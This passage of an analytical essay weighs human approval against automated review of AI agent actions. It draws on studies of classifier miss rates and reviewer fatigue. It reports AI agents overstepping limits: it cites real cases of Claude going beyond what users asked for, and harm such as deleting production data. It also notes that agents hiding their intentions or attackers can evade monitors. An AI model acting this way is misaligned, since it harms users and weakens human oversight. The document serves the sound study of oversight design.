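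Because Choi and colleagues had the answer key, they could simulate each audit 5,000 times and compare the estimates with the truth. GPT-5.5's accuracy on one test of 8,000 questions was 80.54%, and the audits estimated it with almost no bias. With 200 checked answers, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points when they allocated checks in proportion to the size of each confidence band. It was 4.56 points when every band got the same number of checks, because the high-confidence bands held most of the answers and so got too few. A plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, by the standard formula. Most of the benefit therefore comes from sampling at random, and sorting by confidence adds a modest improvement.

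The result also shows that no single allocation of the 400 reviews is best for both catching errors and measuring the error rate. The retailer should concentrate its reviews on low scores to catch errors, but to measure the error rate it should spread them roughly in line with the number of refunds in each band, which would put nearly all of them among the high scores. The split of 300 and 100 is a compromise, and a firm that has just changed its agent has good reason to move more reviews to the random draw.

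Choi and colleagues assume in their main tests that the human checker is always right, which is easy to arrange with multiple-choice questions. They also show what happens when the checker makes mistakes. If a clerk catches half of the errors and never rejects a good refund, the firm's estimate of the error rate will be half the true rate, however many cases she reads. The firm can correct for this only if it knows what share of errors she catches, and it needs cases with known answers to measure that.

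A second model could read every high-scoring case, but it probably wouldn't replace the random human draw. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, in 56 pairings. People still had to check some answers to find out how often each judge accepted right and wrong ones. Using a judge took less human checking than estimating accuracy directly from a random sample in only six pairings, even on assumptions that favoured the judge. On a second test, with questions about images, no pairing did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as much human checking as a random sample. GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time, so a judge that approved every answer would have scored almost as well.

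## The case for a second model checking every action

In the tests by Choi and colleagues, models were mostly poor judges of whether another model's answer was right. Supporters of automated review usually ask the second model different questions, such as whether an action could do serious harm and whether anyone asked for it. Software can answer these at any hour without tiring, for far more actions than people could read. People would then stop approving routine steps and instead set the limits, handle the cases the software can't settle and audit its decisions.

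### Amazon's argument against routine approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, criticized routine human approval in an interview with The Register in June 2026. People who repeatedly have to approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", he said, as quoted by The Next Web. He compared them to a new emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm at first, but whose discipline slips after weeks of false ones until she misses a real emergency. This is an analogy rather than a measurement, though Mitchell and colleagues describe much the same decline.

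Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record that it acted on behalf of a named employee. If the agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible, even if she approved none of the steps. This lets the firm know whom to ask about an outage but doesn't prevent it.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is more specific about what should replace routine approval. Its *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* warns that reviewers with too many decisions approve by reflex and then take the blame. AWS would reserve human review for high-consequence actions, including starting a financial transaction, which would cover every refund the retailer pays. It also gives fixed controls priority over any model's judgement, because an attacker can persuade a language model to ignore its instructions. The retailer's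 payment system, for example, could refuse any refund larger than the original order, whatever the agent or its reviewer concluded. AWS expects that specialised agents may take over some of these controls later.

Amazon also added reviews by senior engineers after incidents that its internal documents linked to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal page.

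### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is the most thoroughly documented automated reviewer in wide use. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order in which the software handles each action:

1. It applies any rules that the user or her organisation has written to allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that allows any Python program.
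2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without further review.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, a separate model that is by default Claude Sonnet 5.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for another way to do the task.

The classifier doesn't check every action. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because programmers can inspect and reverse them through version control. A narrow rule that permits a command can let a harmful variant run without a check by the classifier, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier.

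Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about anything the first flagged. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, and the two together blocked 0.4%.

The second stage also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. The first stage missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

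If ten of an agent's next 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would, at these rates, stop about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent just tries something else. OpenAI made a similar compromise with a separate tool that reviews code. It accepted that the tool would find somewhat fewer problems in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers bypass a reviewer that raises too many.

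Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. It withholds the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions. The disadvantage is that if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether that ID came from a search or the agent made it up.

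By default the classifier blocks more than twenty kinds of action, including running code straight from the internet, deleting cloud storage in bulk, putting changes into production and merging a code change that no person has approved. The user can clear most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "clean up the repo" does not.

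The classifier has one built-in rule that a user's request can't override. It never approves data exfiltration, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own absolute prohibitions.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the session total. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. In an unattended run, there is usually nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's engineering account, Claude Code then ends the run, but according to the later documentation, it withholds the blocked action and lets the agent continue.

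Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026, according to the online guide *Claude Code Auto Mode*. It began as a preview for Team customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage. In August, it became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans the next week. Enterprise customers were to get an email before their default changed.

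### Codex and the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can run commands and edit certain files but can't reach the network. Nobody reviews what it does there. When it needs to do something outside, it asks for permission, and Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

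| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The second model reviewed 7.2% of the actions, and a person decided on 0.03%. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. The retailer could do something similar by letting its agent look up orders without review and requiring review only for payments and customer messages, which would be about two of the ten steps in each refund.

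The Codex reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI, it gets the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can look things up itself. This makes it more likely to identify where a job number came from, but also easier for the agent or a hostile web page to influence. Codex stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

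Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of a set of synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request. They used synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous ones. They also warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. Adversarial testing has found ways past both companies' reviewers, and neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee.

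### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. In May and June 2026 it took sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from customers who had agreed to let it use their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of seven or more out of ten, which covers damage such as deleting rows from a production database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

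This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, partly because the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how often the safety system flagged each kind of session, so auto mode could have done worse overall. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. At Anthropic's rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would contain serious harm.

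Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. If users followed that advice, manual sessions would include more of these changes and would show more severe harm even if both kinds of review were equally good. Other differences could make manual approval look better. For example, auto mode lets the agent work for longer, which gives it more opportunities to do harm in a single session.

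The grading model could favour auto mode too. If it detects the same dangers as the classifier, it will count the harm that the classifier is good at stopping and overlook the harm that both miss. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its earlier tests, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A grader with the same weakness would record these actions as requested by the user.

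Finally, Anthropic sells the product and published the comparison to justify making auto mode the default. A randomized trial would avoid most of these problems if it assigned sessions to the two modes at random and people graded all of them without knowing the mode. Anthropic's controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers is a better comparison between people and the classifier, though it used planted commands instead of real work.

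The 6.3% figure still shows that serious, unrequested harm occurred in sessions where the user was supposed to approve risky actions, so a permission prompt does not reliably prevent it.

### When the agent and the checker share a mistake

One objection to automated review is that the checker may have the same blind spots as the agent. Auto mode has one Claude model check another, and OpenAI's reviewer is itself a Codex agent. The two Claude models also read the same project instructions file, CLAUDE.md. A clear rule in that file, such as "never force push", helps both models, but a mistaken or ambiguous one can mislead them.

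A checker looks better in testing than in use if the tests leave out mistakes it shares with the agent. Suppose that half of the retailer's 200 daily errors come from a clause in the returns policy that both models misread, and that the checker catches 90% of the other errors. It catches 90 of the 200, or 45%, but its measured detection rate would be 90% if the firm tested it without errors from that clause.

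Defenders reply that the checker has a narrower job. The agent is working to finish a task, so it may treat a restriction as an obstacle, while the checker only decides whether the action should go ahead. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations from what the checker sees. Both measures should help most when the agent is overeager, and less when both models get the same fact wrong. A firm could buy the checker from another company, but different models can be wrong on the same cases, as the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested often were.

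A model's misunderstandings don't affect fixed rules, which is a good reason to follow AWS and apply the rules first. But they can enforce only what somebody thought to write down, and many of the retailer's errors would break no safety rule. For example, a refund paid a month after the returns window closed doesn't destroy or leak anything. Auto mode and Auto-review replace the permission prompt, so a firm that wants to know whether the work is correct needs a separate check.

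### Errors of omission

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI-written medical notes to measure a weakness in models that check whether work is correct. AI scribe software listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in such notes. The usual automated check is to give a second model the transcript and the note and ask it to find problems.

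Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes. In each pair, one note was sound and the other had a single planted fault, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. They measured how often a judging model scored the faulty note lower, with 50% expected by chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79–94% for added or altered facts and 50–63% for omissions. When the judges assessed one note at a time, as they would in a clinic, no design reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than sound ones.

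Rewording the question and having several judges vote didn't solve the problem. Fox and colleagues think the cause is that asking "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to examine. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes. A cheaper version, which did both steps in a single request, detected 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%.

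If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the first version would catch about 25 of them and wrongly flag 24 other notes. The second would catch 37 and wrongly flag 56. Both did badly when the missing fact was also mentioned elsewhere in the note.

People may not have this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as plain factual errors. That is a reason to give human reviewers the work where something important may be missing, rather than a random sample.

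The problem could be worse for a reviewer that checks actions one at a time. If the retailer's agent skips the fraud check before it pays a refund, the reviewer has no fraud check to examine, and the payment may look normal. The firm could apply the remedy from the medical notes by listing the steps that every refund requires and having the payment system confirm each one. Ordinary software can do this when the steps are known in advance, but it is harder when the required step depends on the case, such as asking for a photograph because the customer's story doesn't fit the order.

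### Who checks the checker

Automated review leaves people with fewer decisions, which may improve the ones they still make. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Users may reject many of those plans because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure errors caught. The gap still suggests that people engage more when they judge a plan, which is larger and more interesting than a single command.

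However, the people who remain mostly hear about the actions the checker refuses. In OpenAI's example, users heard about three requests and weren't prompted to look at the 713 the reviewer approved, which would include any dangerous ones it missed. AI companies have the same problem, because people there read only a tiny share of what automated monitors flag. As with confidence-based routing, people also have to review a random sample of what the software let through.

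People can also end up setting limits in name only. Anthropic lets an organisation describe in plain language which code repositories, storage and websites the classifier should trust. A Claude Code command can draft these descriptions from the project and recent sessions. The user accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit individual entries only afterwards. A user who accepts it without reading has let the agent's own software propose the limits for its checker. An organisation can guard against the worst results by writing central rules that forbid certain commands, because those rules apply before the classifier and individual developers can't override them. But a developer's own exception can override one of the organisation's ordinary blocking rules.

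When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its engineering account, it says a classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement for a programmer who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for one who had been approving every action carefully. Before replacing its clerks, the retailer would need to know whether their reviews are closer to careful approval or to no check at all.

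## How many errors reviewers catch when errors are rare

Most of the calculations so far assume that a reviewer catches half of the errors she sees. If the true figure is nine in ten, pre-action approval is a strong safeguard and a sample gives a fairly accurate count of the agent's mistakes. If it is one in ten, approval mostly adds delay, and a clean run in a stepped taper is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. Confidence-based routing and automated review also lose much of their value, because reviewers miss most of the errors in the cases sent to them.

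The detection rate, *c*, may also fall as an agent improves. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect.

### Searching for something that is seldom there

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a target in cluttered pictures that somewhat resembled airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to the summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

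Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), but gave half of the participants an extra key that reversed their previous answer. The participants, twenty young adults, looked for a tool among blurred photographs of toys, fruit, clothes and birds, with no time limit.

| Share of pictures with a target | Missed in the 2005 experiment | Missed without the correction key | Missed with the correction key |
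|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% (1% in 2005) | 30% | 31% | 10% |

The people without the correction key missed three times as many rare targets as common ones, even though the researchers had warned them against automatically answering "absent". Those with the key made about as many mistakes at first, then corrected most of those on rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the target but had already given the wrong answer. A programmer may likewise see a problem half a second after approving a command, but by then the command may already be running.

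The correction key doesn't solve the problem in every search. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn, citing later work by Van Wert, Wolfe and others. Pooling several people's judgements doesn't remove the effect either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined up to seven people's labels for each image, and the groups still missed more targets as targets became rarer. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets at 10% prevalence, and a majority vote makes a miss rate that high worse because most of the voters are wrong.

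A more accurate agent still leaves fewer errors after review, even if reviewers become less alert. At the miss rates from 2005, an agent that is wrong in 10% of cases would leave 1.6% of cases wrong after review, and one that is wrong in 1% would leave 0.3%. But review takes about as much staff time for both agents, and it removes 8.4 errors per hundred cases for the first and only 0.7 for the second.

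### Why people miss rare targets

One explanation is that people demand more evidence when a target is unlikely. Statisticians call the amount they demand the criterion. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should report an error when

(chance of seeing this evidence if there is an error) / (chance of seeing it if there isn't) > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

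where *p* is the share of cases with an error. If the two kinds of mistake cost the same, the right-hand side is 1 when half of the cases are wrong and 99 when one in a hundred is. So it is reasonable to become harder to convince as errors become rarer, unless a miss costs far more than a false alarm. For consequential actions it usually does, and a reviewer who follows her ordinary instincts will then let too much through.

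The other long-standing explanation is that people stop looking too soon. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) tested both explanations by gradually raising and lowering the prevalence of targets over 1,000 trials, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). People's criterion for reporting a target shifted with prevalence, as did the time they took to decide that nothing was there. Their underlying ability to tell targets from harmless objects stayed the same. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that, in eye-tracking studies, people also looked at fewer objects in each image when targets were rare. At a refund desk, the equivalent would be closing the file without checking the date of purchase.

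If haste were the only reason people miss rare targets, slowing them down should help. Wolfe and colleagues tried slowing people down and having them search in pairs, but neither improved the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people who face a penalty for fast answers may wait before they start to search. A minimum review time may not help for the same reason, since a reviewer can let the time pass without reading the file.

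A newer explanation is that people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search online for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the software asked whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once a statistical model included mind wandering, prevalence explained little or nothing more in most of the analyses. Dewis and colleagues don't claim that mind wandering is the only cause, partly because that would be hard to reconcile with two decades of earlier results. They also couldn't control when people's minds wandered, so the study is stronger evidence that wandering and misses occur together than that one causes the other.

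The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Breaks and shorter shifts should help a clerk whose mind drifts, but a rested clerk with a strict criterion for flagging errors would still approve an ambiguous refund.

Some experiments find a different pattern. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes that people miss rare targets in moving displays because they stop searching too early. In *Hip fracture or not?*, radiologists became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, but doctors from other fields reported more of them. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, examines whether feedback helps explain such differences. A newly hired clerk may therefore reject too many good refunds at first, and start missing bad ones only after she learns how rare they are.

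### Radiologists and airport screeners

Laboratory volunteers have little at stake, but Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested specialists at work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal caseload of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a test case. One radiologist read each mammogram, and together they missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

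The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues reply that this should have made them less careful. That is a fair point, but a quiet session without clinical duties might have made them more accurate. Misses rose from 12% in the laboratory to 30% in the clinic. If the only change in the radiologists' reading had been that they needed stronger evidence to flag a case, then under the standard statistical model false alarms should have fallen from 27% to about 10%. They fell only to 20%. The gap could be due to chance, since there were only 50 healthy cases, but it could also reflect less thorough searching or some other difference between the two settings.

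The 50 cancers included some that a radiologist had already missed once, so the set was harder than average. The 30% therefore shouldn't be taken as the usual miss rate in breast screening either.

A 2003 laboratory study of radiologists by Gur and colleagues is often cited as evidence that rarity doesn't increase misses, because it found that prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy. But the study measured accuracy by AUROC, which doesn't change if readers merely become more reluctant to report disease, so the result doesn't rule out more missed cancers at low prevalence. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, they found a change in the readers' confidence that was consistent with such reluctance.

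Wolfe and colleagues also found the low-prevalence effect in American airport screeners. Screeners' miss rates in undercover tests have sometimes been far higher than any in the laboratory, reaching 95%, but those tests don't separate the effect of rarity from the effects of poor equipment or well-hidden weapons.

A particular kind of error can also be rare even when errors overall are fairly common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 forbidden items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the ultra-rare ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognising the rare items, so low expectations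 may not explain the whole gap. Both low expectations and lack of practice would affect the retailer's clerks. If the 1% of refunds that are wrong were split evenly among 20 kinds of mistake, each kind would appear in one case in 2,000, and clerks might keep catching the familiar kinds while missing a new one.

### Attention over a shift

Other research looks at how attention declines over time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. In a later simulation of video surveillance, people watched several camera feeds for two hours, during which two threats occurred. They missed about 45% of the threats, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013).

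These tasks differ from reviewing an agent's work because the double jump disappears whether or not anyone notices it, whereas a refund file stays open until the clerk closes it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction between the older vigilance experiments and reading medical images. A clerk whose attention lapses for ten seconds can still read the file afterwards, so her detection rate needn't follow Mackworth's curve.

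The US Transportation Security Administration has limited officers to 30 minutes at a time at the X-ray machine. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), at Sandia National Laboratories, couldn't establish where that limit came from and proposed experiments to test whether it was right. A firm that copies it for people reviewing AI agents would be relying on custom rather than on evidence that 30 minutes is the right length.

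### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested the permission prompt on 1,053 paid professional testers doing coding work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode.

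The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The Anthropic figures for the cases where they disagreed make it possible to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding a person clicking through prompts to auto mode would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People seem to have had more trouble with the commands that the software missed, which weakens the case for relying on hurried human approval to catch them.

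Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the timing at random. People who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would explain part of the drop. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed so many dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six of the early ones, before they had much chance to get tired.

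The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rarity either, because every tester saw exactly one dangerous command. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so readers can't tell whether those who refused the dangerous one recognised the danger or just refuse commands now and then.

Anthropic's figures from real use also don't show how many of the approved commands were bad. The company takes the 97% approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many users click by reflex, but if 99% of the commands were safe, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%. The higher rejection rate for plans, 39%, doesn't provide the missing number either.

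### Other people's projects

The testers weren't working on their own code, which could have pushed the result in either direction. A tester with nothing to lose might approve a command that deletes a folder just to get on with the job, while a programmer with months of work in that folder has a reason to read the command first. Programmers also know things about their own projects that testers don't. As *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, a developer has to judge both what a command will do and whether it fits the task she delegated. For example, a command to erase a database may be obviously wrong to someone who only asked for a spelling correction.

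On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. They had approved prompts for only one session, while many of Claude Code's users have been doing it for months. The test commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a command in ordinary use may be harmful only because of something the agent did ten steps earlier.

The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often users catch dangerous commands in their own work. It better supports the conclusion that a prompt alone doesn't make people look, since paid professionals approved obviously dangerous text when their attention was on something else. To test people on their own projects, a company would have to show false commands to its customers or staff, with their consent, and make sure that none of them ran.

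### When unsafe requests are common

People do better when unsafe requests are frequent and reviewing is their only job. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file that it has built from the raw invoices. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

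| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of every step | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

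Even when half of the requests were unsafe, people who saw an ordinary prompt approved more than half of the unsafe ones. Many of them couldn't have done better by concentrating harder, because the evidence wasn't on the screen. People also took longer on the screens with more evidence, so the study can't separate the effect of information from the effect of time. In the last two rows, the faster screen had the better result, which suggests that time isn't decisive, but the difference in results could be due to chance.

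The gap between the 45% and Anthropic's 13.6% may not be due to rarity, because the volunteers had been told to review, while Anthropic's testers had coding to do and the prompts interrupted it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people take more care when they see fewer prompts. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants reviewed every action. Others first wrote standing rules, such as "never" for deleting things or "ask" for spending money, and then saw only about 11 prompts. The published figures imply that the people who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, and those with rules about 40%. Under the rules, 148 overreaching actions went through, and a person had approved 133 of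 them.

So cutting the number of prompts didn't make people more careful. But eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and some participants may have approved an unrequested action because they liked it.

Expertise doesn't guarantee a high detection rate. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients, a task much closer to their ordinary work. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

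These rates change the retailer's break-even point. If a review costs $1, 1% of refunds are wrong, and clerks catch half of the errors, approval pays for itself when the unrecoverable loss from a wrong refund is above $200. The break-even loss rises to $333 if clerks catch 30% of errors, about $735 if they catch 13.6%, and $2,000 if they catch 5%.

### Approvals that rise with experience

The best evidence on how reviewers change over months comes from open-source software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, over about seven months in 2025. It divided each person's reviews into tenths, from earliest to latest. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' pull requests in the earliest tenth and 42.4% in the latest. They requested changes on 11.2% in the earliest tenth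 and 5.6% in the latest, and their comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

The extremes make the change look larger than it was for a typical reviewer. Between the first and second halves of reviewers' records, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers approved more often, while 28% approved less often. Even at the end, they approved fewer than half of the pull requests, which is far from approving everything unread.

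Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern better than justified trust does. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their commenting most. They argue that someone who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before.

That argument is weak. Reviewers have less to comment on when code is better, so approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers were just as careful. A person with good reason to trust an agent should also spend less time checking it, for the same reason that a firm with a reliable agent can review a smaller sample.

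The comparison with human programmers has the same limitation. Between January and June 2025, the approval rate for people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%. By July the rate for agents had risen from 30.7% to 41.7%. Reviewers had therefore probably not become more lenient about everything, but the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved. All four main agents received updates that year, and reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give them.

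Yu and colleagues found that the size of the pull requests stayed flat and that approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date. But pull requests of the same size can differ in quality. Reviewers also gain experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate with a median of 17 reviews per person. The time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which probably measures how long it waited in a queue.

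The study did not measure whether the code was any good, as its authors acknowledge. Researchers could estimate this by counting what share of the approved changes the projects later reversed or had to repair. If that share stayed level or fell as approvals rose, the reviewers' trust was probably justified.

Trust and habituation can also act together. Suppose that an agent's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, while its reviewers' detection rate falls from 60% to 20%. The share of cases left wrong stays at 0.8%. The reviewers were right that the agent had improved, but they relaxed enough to cancel out the improvement.

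### A simulated reviewer who tires

If reviewing tires people, sending them more cases could let more harm through. Turan simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent. A model scored each action for risk, and those above a threshold went to a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous one was

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the number she can do before she begins to tire. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is perfect for the first 25 cases. She then loses two percentage points with each case until she reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

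| Capacity, *C* | Share sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The least danger gets through when the reviewer sees 64–72% of the actions. If she sees fewer, the software allows too many dangerous actions by itself, and if she sees more, she gets too tired to catch them.

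Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to real reviewers, as the paper states. The result follows from that assumption, so the simulation can't be evidence that people behave this way. Anthropic's testers started at about 17%, not 100%. The formula also has no term for how rare the dangerous actions are.

The 64–72% range also depends on an unusual set of actions. Turan chose hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125, about two-thirds, as needing approval or a block. A firm whose agent is wrong 1% of the time has no reason to aim near that range.

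The model is more useful as a guide to the order of reviews. In it, an extra review does harm only if it comes before a dangerous action and pushes that action into the part of the session when the reviewer is tired. A firm that reviews work after the fact could therefore put the riskiest cases first. On Turan's assumptions, adding routine cases at the end would then waste time but wouldn't make the reviewer miss more dangerous actions. Firms have less control over the order when they approve actions in advance, because requests arrive as the agent makes them.

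### An experiment that would settle it

In ordinary work, errors become rarer as an agent improves, while its volume grows and leaves each reviewer with more cases and less time for each. The effects of these changes are hard to separate, as they were for Anthropic's testers. By the fiftieth prompt, the testers had spent longer at the screen and had also seen a long run of harmless commands, and either could have dulled their attention.

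To separate these causes, an experimenter would randomly assign reviewers to different combinations of error rate (such as 1%, 5% or 20% of cases), time per case (such as 15 seconds, 30 seconds or two minutes) and cases per shift (such as 50 or 200). The reviewers should be people who do this work, reading the kinds of files they normally read, and the experimenter must know the right answer to every case. The results would also need to include how many good cases reviewers rejected, since a reviewer can catch more errors just by rejecting more cases.

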